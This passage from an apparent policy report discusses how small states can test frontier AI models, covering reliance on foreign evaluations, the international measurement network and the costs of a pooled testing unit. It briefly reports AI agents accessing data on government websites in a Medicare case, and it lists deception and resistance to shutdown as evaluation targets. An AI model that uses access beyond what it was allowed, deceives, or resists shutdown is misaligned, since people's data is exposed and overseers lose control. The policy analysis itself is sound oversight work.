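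In the Medicare case, HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This might deter the next company, but a power to demand information would have been more useful in September. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites. With that power, a regulator could have ordered the company on the day of the first notice to search its records for other Australian victims and report by a fixed date.

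### Relying on foreign tests

A small regulatory unit cannot test every frontier model itself. Medicines regulators solved a similar problem with *regulatory reliance*, which means giving weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. Singapore's medicines regulator, for example, offers a shorter review for a drug that one trusted foreign regulator has approved, and an even shorter one if two have.

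Regulators that rely on another regulator's assessment still need local evidence. A drug regulator, for example, can ask for a small "bridging" study if a drug may work differently in the local population, or for proof that the drug remains stable in a hot, humid climate. AI models need similar checks when local languages, computer systems or uses differ from those in the original test.

| What the foreign test measured | Can a small state accept it? | What to repeat locally |
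|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Mostly | A sample of requests in local languages |
| General hacking skill | Mostly | Attacks on sealed copies of the country's own systems |
| Deception or resistance to shutdown | Yes, since few small units could repeat it well | Whether the country will use the same version |
| Refusal of harmful requests in English | Only for English | The same requests in each main language |
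| Accuracy in hospitals | Partly | Trials with local records, medicines and staff |

Brookings recommends a similar division of work, in which countries share testing but keep control over language, deployment and uses in particular sectors.

The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug's approval rests on a legally required review of data that the company had to submit. Outside the EU, a foreign AI institute may have tested only what the developer volunteered, and there may be no approval to rely on. Unlike a drug, a model or its filters can also change within days, so a state that relies on foreign tests should accept a result only for a stated version and ask for a new test after a major change.

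The state should also check some foreign test results itself. Suppose a foreign report covers 200 test questions and 10% of the recorded results are wrong. If local staff repeat 20 questions chosen at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). This catches careless work with little effort, but it cannot show whether the foreign institute asked the right questions. If the report overlooks a danger, every country that relies on it will miss that danger too.

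#### What the international network shares

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members, which include Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, mainly share testing methods and run joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. A Kiswahili-speaking country would have learned little about this weakness from an English test.

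Membership gives Kenya tested methods and colleagues to consult at low cost, but no right to see a developer's internal models or to read confidential results that a developer has shared only with Britain. Members with more resources tend to choose the methods and the agenda. A smaller member can influence the work most where it has something the others need, such as native speakers who can judge whether a translated request is realistic.

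### A national unit or a share in one

States could go beyond sharing methods and jointly fund a testing unit. In a hypothetical example, each technical specialist costs $250,000 a year and the national unit employs ten. Ten states share a unit of sixty specialists, but each keeps its own staff for local tests, incidents and legal decisions.

| Yearly cost | National unit | Pooled unit | One state's share of the pool |
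|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists | $2.5m | $15m | $1.5m |
| Computing | $1.5m | $6m | $0.6m |
| Sealed test environment | $1m | $3m | $0.3m |
| Staff who stay at home | $1.5m | – | $1.5m |
| Total | $6.5m | $24m | $3.9m |

The national unit is not unusually small. Australia's A$30 million, spread over four years, would be a little over US$5 million a year.

Suppose an assessment takes five specialists ten weeks. The national unit could complete about ten a year and the pooled unit about sixty. If developers release thirty important models a year, the national unit would miss two-thirds of them, while the pool could assess each one twice. Each member would also save $2.6 million.

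The pool could survive some departures. With five members, each would pay $6.3 million ($4.8 million for the joint unit and $1.5 million at home), slightly less than a national unit would cost. With four, each would pay $7.5 million, so national units would be cheaper unless the members cut the joint unit's budget. A founding agreement should therefore require long notice before a member leaves. Members could also pay according to national income, since an equal share may be too much for a country like Kenya.

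Members would have to agree on what to test first. A country facing an election may want to test models for political manipulation while its partners want to test for hacking. The agreement could reserve part of the unit's time for each member's requests. Pooling would also do little to protect members if the US government restricts access. Its June 2026 order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and a similar order could shut out the joint unit's foreign staff.

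A state that joins a pool still needs a few technical people at home to question the joint unit's conclusions and run the local tests. It also needs its own incident desk. When a developer reports that its agent has entered a government system, officials have to find the system's owner and contain the damage within hours, and a joint unit in another country cannot do that.
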